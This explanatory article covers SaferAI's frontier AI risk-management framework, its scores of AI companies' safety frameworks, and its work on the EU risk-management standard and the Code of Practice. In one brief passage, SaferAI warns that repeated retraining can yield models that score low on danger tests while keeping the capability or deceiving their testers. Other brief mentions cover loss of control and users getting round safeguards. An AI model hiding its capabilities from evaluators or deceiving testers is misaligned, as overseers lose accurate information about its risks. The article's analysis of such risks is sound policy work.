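# SaferAI: company risk ratings, European standards and the EU Code of Practice

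## SaferAI's founding and its approach to risk management

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on risk management for advanced AI. It adapts methods from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries for the companies that train the most capable AI models. SaferAI publishes ratings of how those companies handle risk, helps write European technical standards, and builds numerical models of how AI could cause large-scale harm.

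Siméon Campos founded SaferAI. Adam Gleave, who gave it a grant through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, dates the founding to 2023. Campos had worked for a year on a language-model start-up in 2021. According to the Foresight Institute, which made him a fellow in 2024, he had also co-founded EffiSciences, a nonprofit that trained hundreds of French students in AI safety.

Manifund's page on the grant lists the early team's roles. Campos was executive director. Henry Papadatos, the managing director, handled the technical side of the company ratings, and Gábor Szórád handled their product development. Malcolm Murray, a former managing vice-president at the research firm Gartner, led research on quantitative risk assessment. Chloé Touzet, who had spent five years as a researcher at the OECD, ran policy, and James Gealy ran standards. Most of the senior people had made their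 careers outside AI, which suited an organisation whose main idea was that AI companies should learn from older industries. Gealy, for instance, had spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he worked on the testing and launch of resupply craft for the International Space Station, according to his OECD profile. Papadatos, by contrast, had done technical research on language models at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his OECD profile.

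Siméon Campos began working on standards almost two years before SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, and possibly before SaferAI existed. On 25 October 2023, he posted an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, under the name simeon_c. He mentioned in it that he had worked for about ten months in CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and ISO/IEC, their international counterparts, alongside risk specialists from the car and medical-device industries. That puts the start of his standards work around the end of 2022. The OECD's author page for him also lists *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article of 5 July 2023 whose summary calls for "unprecedented safety measures to develop frontier AI systems".

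### The dispute over early company policies

The October essay attacked responsible scaling policies, a kind of document that had appeared only a month before. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had described them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or scaling them up. These documents are now generally called frontier safety frameworks, and they set out publicly how a company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts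 twelve published policies, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later.

Campos compared METR's outline with ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management. Under that guideline, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then identifies risks, estimates them, and reduces them to within that limit. In Campos's reading, the AI policies skipped the first step and started with capabilities that a company could test for. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its policy that a model in one of its risk tiers was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that a one in ten chance and a one in a thousand chance could both be called unlikely, and that after an accident nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck. He found a similar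 gap in METR's material, which proposed as a danger line the point at which a model lets most people with a life-sciences degree match specialists in developing a bioweapon. He argued that without a stated level of acceptable harm, there is no way to say whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only a tenth of them.

Campos also objected that the policies contained no systematic search for risks, even though the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible. He criticised METR for offering companies what he called a "white knight clause", which allows a developer that considers itself responsible to race ahead to keep worse actors from getting there first. He argued that this clause cancelled the commitment because every company considers itself responsible. He conceded that the ISO guidelines were also weak and would need a great deal of work before they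 suited general-purpose AI, and that the company policies contained useful material on testing, threat modelling and conditions for stopping.

Defenders of the policies did not claim that they were sufficient. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by someone who had helped to refine the idea, argued that even a preliminary policy reduces risk, because it makes protective measures urgent and raises the chance of a pause if those measures come too late. It also said that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. A commenter under Campos's post agreed that the existing policies fell short, but thought the real disagreement was the political question of whether writing them into law early makes stricter law easier or harder to pass later. The commenter expected more opportunities to legislate as AI became more important to the economy, while Campos expected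 risks to rise before regulators had time to revise a weak first version. Lawmakers have since begun to build company frameworks into reporting requirements, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, observe. Both sides had foreseen this, but it is still undecided whether the first versions will be tightened in time.

SaferAI made the same complaint to OpenAI in 2024. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which SaferAI submitted to OpenAI for feedback, praised several improvements on Anthropic's policy, including safety tests at every doubling of effective computing power (Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase) and a board with power to overrule the chief executive. SaferAI's main request was that OpenAI attach a likelihood and a severity to each capability threshold.

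### The framework of February 2025

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described what SaferAI wanted companies to do. It came out in February 2025, the month by which the original Seoul signatories had promised their policies. The paper criticizes existing policies for hardly referring to the literature on risk management and for departing from its norms without saying why. It bases this criticism on two earlier analyses, including SaferAI's own assessment of OpenAI. The framework's four components are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

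Risk identification starts from published lists of known risks. A developer may leave a risk out only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must document the reason. Testers from inside and outside the company then probe the model without a fixed list of dangers, a practice known as open-ended red teaming. They might find, for example, that a model with a long context length could help with dangerous biology it never learned in training if a user gives it enough text. For the risks on the list, the developer builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a hazard could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. In an AI risk model, one step might be a criminal gang using a language model to find security flaws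 in software.

Analysis and evaluation begin with a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. If severity is hard to quantify, the paper allows a scenario with a probability, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The authors think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No regulator had done so for AI, and no AI developer had stated such a tolerance, so the authors ask developers to set their own publicly, after consultation.

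Engineers cannot directly measure a yearly probability of disaster by testing a half-trained model, so the framework translates the tolerance into two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. Their thresholds are paired, so if the model reaches a given KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the corresponding KCI threshold. In notation that the paper does not use, let T be the tolerance, k the KRI threshold and c the strength of the control. The risk model gives an estimate R(k, c) of the remaining risk, and the company must keep R(k, c) ≤ T. Once the company has fixed T and k, it must meet a minimum c.

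If the company cannot reach that minimum, it must pause development until it can. This is the strictest rule in the paper, and it is more restrictive than it may seem. According to the paper, few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice c is more or less fixed and a developer can mainly vary how capable its models become.

They illustrate the pairing with a fictional case. A company divides its risk tolerance among the capabilities it wants to develop. Because it has chosen to improve its models at coding, it assigns a large share to AI-assisted cyberattacks, with a limit of a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. The KRI is the model's score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with a threshold of 60%. The KCI is "security level 3" on a published scale of how hard a model is to steal. The company must have level 3 in place only once the model scores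 60%. If its security is still at level 2 at that point, work stops until it reaches level 3.

The paper suggests setting figures like the 60% through expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists where data are missing. A panel could, for example, identify the cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to the probability that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company. Tasks chosen this way would form a benchmark whose scores correspond to real-world risk. The 60% in the example is an invented illustration, and a footnote acknowledges that links between benchmark scores and real-world risk remain hard to establish. The pair also covers only theft. A customer can misuse the model through the company's own service without stealing it, so the company would need a separate KCI for misuse, such as the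 number of conversations per month in which users get round the model's safeguards.

Risk treatment means meeting the KCI thresholds. Containment measures restrict who can access the model, and deployment measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs or identity checks on customers, limit what users can do with it. For highly dangerous models the paper adds assurance processes, which give positive evidence that a model capable of great harm will not cause it. The paper states that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for a large language model. Under the section on treatment, developers need only "credible plans" to create such processes, which is less strict than the framework's own rule that development should halt if a required control does not exist. Developers must also keep measuring KRIs and KCIs during training and after release, since an AI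 system, unlike an aircraft, might do harm before it enters service.

Governance determines who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Each risk has an owner, a named senior manager who is accountable for it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but owns no risks, so that they do not review their own work. The board supervises management, and internal auditors report to a board committee so that they are independent of the executives whose work they examine. The paper also recommends protection for staff who raise concerns, outside auditors, public disclosure of risks, and incident reports to outside bodies such as an industry association or a regulator. The company keeps an up-to-date risk register that lists every risk with its owner, its indicators, and its level before and after safeguards.

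### Why most of the work comes before training

Only two of these steps, measuring the KRIs and open-ended red teaming, have to wait for the model itself. A company can write its risk models, set its risk tolerance and fix its thresholds before the final training run, and the paper recommends doing so. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that leaves the analysis until shortly before release will be under commercial pressure to find the risk acceptable. Developers can forecast which thresholds the next model will cross, and so which safeguards to prepare, by using scaling laws, the observed regularities that link a model's size and computing power to its performance. They still have to check the forecast by testing during training. In a forum post on the paper, SaferAI argued that this timing also benefits companies, because risk work done alongside research does not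 delay the release of safe products.

SaferAI gave a more technical reason in its earlier comments to OpenAI. A company might wait until a model in training crosses a danger threshold, then go back to the last saved version, adjust the training data and try again until the model tests below the threshold. SaferAI warned that such late changes tend to be shallow, and that repeated attempts select for models that score low on the test while keeping the underlying ability or, in the worst case, for models that deceive their testers.

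### Estimating risk without accident data

The main objection to this approach is that AI lacks the accident records and settled methods that make such calculations possible for aircraft and reactors. An unsupported probability could make a company's decisions seem more precise than they are.

In 2023 Campos cited nuclear power as a precedent for estimating risks that have little track record. Reactor failures in the 1970s were too rare to show how often they would happen, so there was too little data to settle disagreements among experts, industry and the public. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment in these conditions, breaking a rare disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each. SaferAI recommended the same approach to OpenAI. It proposed using records from comparable software companies to estimate how likely an employee is to leak a model, and asking experts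 about steps that have no records. It argued that even a range as wide as 0.1% to 1% would be informative, and that although a first attempt might feel "very noisy", each repetition would improve on the last.

The nuclear precedent is good evidence that an industry can start estimating risk before it has the data, but weaker evidence that the early numbers deserve trust, and the framework relies heavily on those numbers. An estimated range of 0.1% to 1% just meets a 1% limit. If the range were 0.2% to 2%, the decision to stop development would depend on which end the company chose to believe. Campos also points out in his essay that engineers know how a reactor works and how it can fail, whereas nobody understands large language models in that way. This makes reactors the easier case, but Campos drew a different conclusion. He describes the purpose of risk management as showing that risk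 is below an acceptable level, so "we don't know" counts as a failure by the developer and does not justify continuing. Better estimates will not settle who should bear this burden of proof. People who place it on developers will see the missing data as an argument for caution, while those who place it on critics will see it as an argument against the numbers.

In the 2025 paper, Campos and colleagues write that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI harms would come about, and that existing quantitative methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. According to SaferAI's forum post, thresholds should depend on how a company deploys a model and how many copies it runs, as well as on what the model can do, but the authors deliberately left out deployment and the number of copies to stay close to what developers already practised. Existing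 standards could not simply fill these gaps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) says that risk management standards have well-developed terms and practices, but that those for AI predate general-purpose models and change too slowly to fit them well.

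## The ratings of AI companies, 2024 and 2025

SaferAI published its first company ratings on 2 October 2024, four months before its framework paper came out. It rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI on a scale from 0 (non-existent risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, a "moderate" grade, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). OpenAI and Google DeepMind received "weak" grades, and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak" ones. Campos said xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing on risk management.

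The graders read what companies had published about red teaming, threat modelling and safeguards, and did not test any models. The criteria covered risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. In a forum post on the method, SaferAI said it had left out internal governance for the time being because governance affects all the other criteria, and scoring it separately might count it twice. The ratings did not yet reflect a recent update to Anthropic's policy.

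Companies did worst on risk tolerance, which SaferAI considered the most important part and which Campos had accused companies of skipping in 2023. As an example, the post describes an argument SaferAI's staff had often run into about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are enough for models at the matching level of dangerous capability. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people, while the other puts the chance of it at about 5% and finds that acceptable. More testing will not settle the argument, because the two disagree about how much risk to take.

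Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments did their own assessments. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in AI, endorsed the project and said companies should not "grade their own homework". Chow reported that SaferAI's main funders at the time were Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

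### The July 2025 round

SaferAI published new ratings on 17 July 2025, this time as percentages. TIME gave the scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. No company rated better than "weak". Meta had risen from 14% and xAI from 0%, while Anthropic had fallen about nine points from its earlier 2.2 out of 5 (44%). Google DeepMind had also fallen. It had scored twice as much as Meta in 2024, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), but now ranked below it.

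The 2024 and 2025 ratings are not directly comparable, because SaferAI changed what it graded. In 2024 it used all public documents, including research papers and the system cards that companies publish with new models. In 2025 it used only the companies' frontier safety frameworks, and it added governance to the criteria. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, which no longer counted towards its rating. SaferAI told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences.

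Some of the changes in the ratings did reflect real changes at the companies. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed commitments to deal with insider threats by the time it had models that capable. Campos called this "very bad process". He also criticised Google DeepMind for making few solid commitments and for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information. A score based only on the company's framework could not reflect the missing safety information, which is a matter of conduct. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports did not cover all of the company's safety efforts or all the industry benchmarks. SaferAI would accept that the reports left out some safety efforts, since it had narrowed the scope on purpose.

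Stelling and colleagues later gave two reasons for this. A framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but if its current policy does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether it still happens. Large companies also publish more than small ones, so counting papers would give them an advantage from volume alone.

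### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues describe the method most fully in a paper released in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. The paper covers the twelve companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit and had published one. It excludes Mistral, which SaferAI had rated in 2024, because Mistral had not published a framework.

The paper has 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate judgements. Each criterion has a checklist. The one for qualitative risk tolerance requires the framework to clearly state a tolerance for each area of risk, which can be a described scenario. Graders then choose one of seven scores. A score of 0% means no mention of the matter, 10% bare acknowledgement, 25% sparse detail, 50% a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% exemplary treatment. The other two scores are 75% and 90%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will",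 because outsiders cannot hold a company to the weaker wording. On some criteria, a company can make up for weaker wording by letting third parties check what it does.

SaferAI sets the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes its own index of AI companies, reproduced the weights and five companies' scores in the grading sheets *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025). One criterion is whether a company will halt development if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. It makes up 20% of its section, which makes up 65% of one of the four equally weighted dimensions, so it accounts for 3.25% of the final score. Meta scored 90% on it and Google DeepMind 10%, a difference of 2.6 points in the final score, which is more than Meta's two-point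 lead over Google DeepMind in July.

One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The team published its reasons for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can challenge individual judgements. It did not give a figure for how often the graders initially disagreed, which would have shown how much the results depend on who does the scoring.

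| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (moderate) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | weak | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | – | – | 24% |
| Meta | very weak | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | weak | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% |
| Amazon | – | – | 18% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 (very weak) | 18% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | – | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | – | 11% |
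| Naver | – | – | 10% |
| Cohere | – | – | 8% |
| Mistral AI | very weak | – | – |

The median score in the December paper is 18%. The paper describes its benchmark as aspirational because it comes from SaferAI's February 2025 framework, which draws on industries with decades of practice. It adds that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The paper calculates a "peer ceiling" to show what is already possible. This is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion. The company would score 47% on risk identification, 28% on analysis and evaluation, 54% on treatment and 75% on governance. The four dimensions count equally, so its overall score would be 51%, almost three times the median.

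The 28% is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's score in that dimension, but other companies beat OpenAI on some criteria, so the imaginary company should score higher. G42 scored 90% against OpenAI's 10% for setting security targets, Google DeepMind 50% against 25% for basing thresholds on risk models, and Meta 75% against 50% for describing a risk tolerance in words. With the July weights, these three criteria alone would raise the dimension's ceiling to about 36% and the overall ceiling to about 53%.

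The correction hardly changes the headline figure, but it weakens one of the paper's interpretations. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist and companies have failed to adopt them, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. They base this partly on the small gap in risk analysis between the median (17%) and the ceiling. With the corrected ceiling, that gap is at least 19 points rather than the paper's 11, still far below the 55-point gap in governance.

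### What the frameworks lack

Most of the companies' frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and some form of manipulation or loss of control. Almost none has a process for finding dangers outside its list. Eight companies scored 0% on this and the other four scored 10%. OpenAI did better in an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, where it set up a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

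Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gives a lower figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and sets no tolerance for loss of control. Other frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Risk tolerance was also the weakest area in 2024, and although companies had written a good deal since then, they had not answered the question SaferAI cared about most.

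Governance showed the largest differences between companies. Anthropic was the only one with a clear equivalent of an executive risk officer, and G42 was the only one with a formal risk committee at management level. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, while Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it placed its framework under the company's general audit procedures. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

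Companies outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon described its security measures in the most detail, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. The leaders could copy these provisions, but the authors point out that a company not building the most dangerous models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

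### Weakened commitments

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both revisions contained weaker wording. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through red teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it "may" do so if monitoring after release suggests this is needed. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaces three named councils responsible for safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

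This last change brought Google DeepMind closer to the rest of the industry. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a rule, one company's lower standards give the others a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has answered that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

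Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a vaguer document does not prove weaker practice. They object that the companies gave no reasons for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company was correcting its document or weakening its commitments. Google DeepMind's overall score was 20% in both July and December, so the total did not show the changes in its component scores. Its score for analysis and evaluation fell from 31% to 21% and its governance score from 16% to 11%, but its score for risk identification rose from 17% to 22%.

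### Reliability and SaferAI's work for G42

Comparing the July and December scores also shows how stable SaferAI's judgements are. Stelling and colleagues report revisions only by xAI and Google DeepMind, so the other companies' scores should have stayed about the same. Their totals did, but some component scores changed a lot. Meta's score for its promise to halt development fell from 90% to 50%, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for describing risk thresholds in words also fell by 40 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues state that SaferAI keeps its method fixed over time, but at least one criterion became stricter. It required a risk tolerance for "most" risks in the July sheet and for "all" risks in the December paper. Some figures within the paper are also inconsistent. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in the results table and 42% in the discussion.

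Differences of a few points are therefore too small to rank companies by. The wide gap between Cohere and either Anthropic or OpenAI is much more reliable.

The scores also measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with strong internal practices and a short public document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to publish these commitments because outsiders need something to hold them to. But companies have a legal reason to be careful. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it could most easily be fined for breaking the firmly worded commitments that SaferAI rewards.

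SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that placed third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, which do not explain what SaferAI contributed or whether the same people graded the result. G42's best marks, of 90%, are for its risk committee, annual external audits, security targets and promises to share information. It scored only 17% on risk identification and 18% on analysis and evaluation, so SaferAI's help did not produce a high score throughout. Even so, taking advice from whoever wrote a test gives a company an advantage in it, so there is reason to treat G42's third place with caution. The effect on the peer ceiling is small, because with the July weights G42's lead over the next company on risk committees adds about one point.

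### Comparison with other indexes

SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but other indexes place Google DeepMind well ahead. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each index includes. The Future of Life Institute asked six experts to grade companies in six domains. For the safety frameworks domain it used SaferAI's analysis, and both companies received a D+. Google DeepMind's lead came from the other five, with a B against Meta's D for information sharing and a C+ against a D+ for current harms, which includes how models perform on safety benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues explain Meta's lead in their own ranking by its more explicit commitments to risk modelling and to monitoring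 after release, where Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion. The broader index is more useful for judging which company does more about safety, while SaferAI's is more useful for finding out what a company has committed to do.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both gave company frameworks low marks, but because they shared material, their marks do not independently confirm each other. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that edition, but its own panel now did all the scoring. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-.

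### Effects on companies

SaferAI hoped that public ratings would push companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation is at stake, but they don't name any company that changed its framework because of a SaferAI rating. The best candidate is xAI, which released a draft framework in February 2025, after Campos had hoped in October 2024 that it would publish something within six months. But xAI had already promised a framework in Seoul in May 2024, before any rating existed, and the deadline was February 2025. The same deadline could explain Meta's improvement.

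The aftermath of the July 2025 round is discouraging. A month later, xAI published its final framework, which removed specific capability thresholds from its February draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in many places. So far, the clearest case of SaferAI changing what a company wrote is the G42 framework, where SaferAI worked with the company directly.

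Anthropic's first place is based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company released version 3, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and published a long explanation of why. In the March 2026 revision of its paper, SaferAI mentions the change and praises the explanation as more open than what other companies had offered, but does not score the new version. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. It listed SaferAI's ranking as updated that month, so the figures in the December paper are probably no longer SaferAI's latest.

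## The European risk management standard and the Code of Practice

The European Commission can fine companies under the EU's AI Act, whereas a rating can only damage their reputation. SaferAI has tried to influence two texts that spell out what the Act requires. One is a European standard on risk management for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The other is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025.

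The two texts differ in legal force. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, it gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos claimed that companies following the Code also gain a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

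Signing the Code does not give companies the presumption of conformity, which Papadatos had presented as their main incentive to adopt it. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but they attach the presumption only to harmonised standards. The European Commission likewise describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Most of the large developers signed without the presumption.

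### How a draft becomes a European standard

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. Experts join through their national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. Commission officials attend meetings to check that the drafts match the law, but take no part in the drafting.

A working group first has to settle its own members' comments. For the risk management draft, prEN 18228, these included more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run. The Commission then assesses the draft before it goes to public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that during the enquiry anyone in a member country can comment through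 the national body, and the national bodies have twelve weeks to vote. To pass, a draft needs enough countries in favour and enough votes when weighted by population.

A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. But the work was running late, which Commission officials blamed on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and to leave comments from it for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

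A draft standard can still be voted down at enquiry. A companion standard on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). After revision, it became the first published standard supporting the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

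The risk management standard is further behind. The working group finished its draft in December 2025, and the enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. Finland's comment period closed on 9 July, while DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 11 November. CEN and CENELEC had wanted the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, but iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027.

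The delay mattered less because the law's own timetable also slipped. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, when no standard on risk management existed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. If citation in the Official Journal takes three months, as it did for the quality standard, companies will have about five months to use the risk management standard before the first duties apply, roughly five years after Campos began working on standards.

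### What prEN 18228 requires

Under the enquiry draft, a provider starts by setting a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then identifies hazards in the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and describes the scenarios in which each could cause harm. It estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first for each risk and then overall. The provider must also test the system, keep a risk management file, and continue collecting information once the system is on the market.

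In 2023, Campos accused AI companies of abandoning this order, in which the acceptance criteria come first. But the draft meets only part of what SaferAI has asked for. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", whereas SaferAI proposed in its framework that regulators set the limit. The draft defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but according to a note, severity need not be a number.

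The draft also covers a different kind of harm from the catastrophes that concern SaferAI: harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Covert surveillance counts as interference with privacy even if the person never notices it. Property damage counts only where it can lead to injury or interference with rights, so the cyberattack costing $500 million in SaferAI's worked example would not qualify because of the financial loss alone.

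### SaferAI's part in the standards work

James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, supports JTC 21 and its international counterpart, particularly on the risk management standard, according to his OECD profile. Campos says he worked in the European and international bodies during 2023. In November 2025, SaferAI staff attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. About 200 people had registered for the meeting.

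Nobody outside the committee can tell which clauses SaferAI influenced, because JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential while work is under way. SaferAI does not appear to have led the project. Renaud di Francesco chaired the task group on the standard until his death at the end of 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* names two convenors, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, neither from SaferAI.

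The draft's resemblance to SaferAI's ideas is weak evidence of influence, since both draw on the same sources. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices, and its definitions of risk, hazard and harm from general guides on product safety that are older than SaferAI. Gealy and Campos may well have helped keep the text close to those sources, but many of the other experts may have too.

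Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Who wrote the Code

SaferAI had a smaller part in the Code. Nine independent experts, none of them from SaferAI, led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, three as chairs and six as vice-chairs. One of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio, had endorsed SaferAI's first ratings. The other two were Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. Papadatos gave feedback through a public process that gathered input from more than 1,400 stakeholders.

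Campos (2025) said in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the Code took ten months of work, four drafts and more than ten workshops with model providers. He did not claim authorship. He said that the Code had "largely improved upon" the framework SaferAI published in February 2025, and he traced the Code's structure to methods shared by the chemical, aviation and nuclear power industries. SaferAI's framework draws on the same methods, so similar provisions do not show that the drafters took them from SaferAI.

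### The Code's risk management cycle

The safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers write a framework that describes their whole risk management process, and a report on each model that shows how they applied it. According to Campos, most of the effort goes into a developer's most capable model, because a company that has shown its largest model to be safe has little extra to do for smaller ones with similar safeguards.

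The cycle begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. When the Code came out, Papadatos found no company framework that covered all four properly. Anthropic's left out manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks. Campos gave the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from the text a user gives it. Early language models lacked this ability, and when it appeared, it made possible new kinds of misuse that nobody had planned for.

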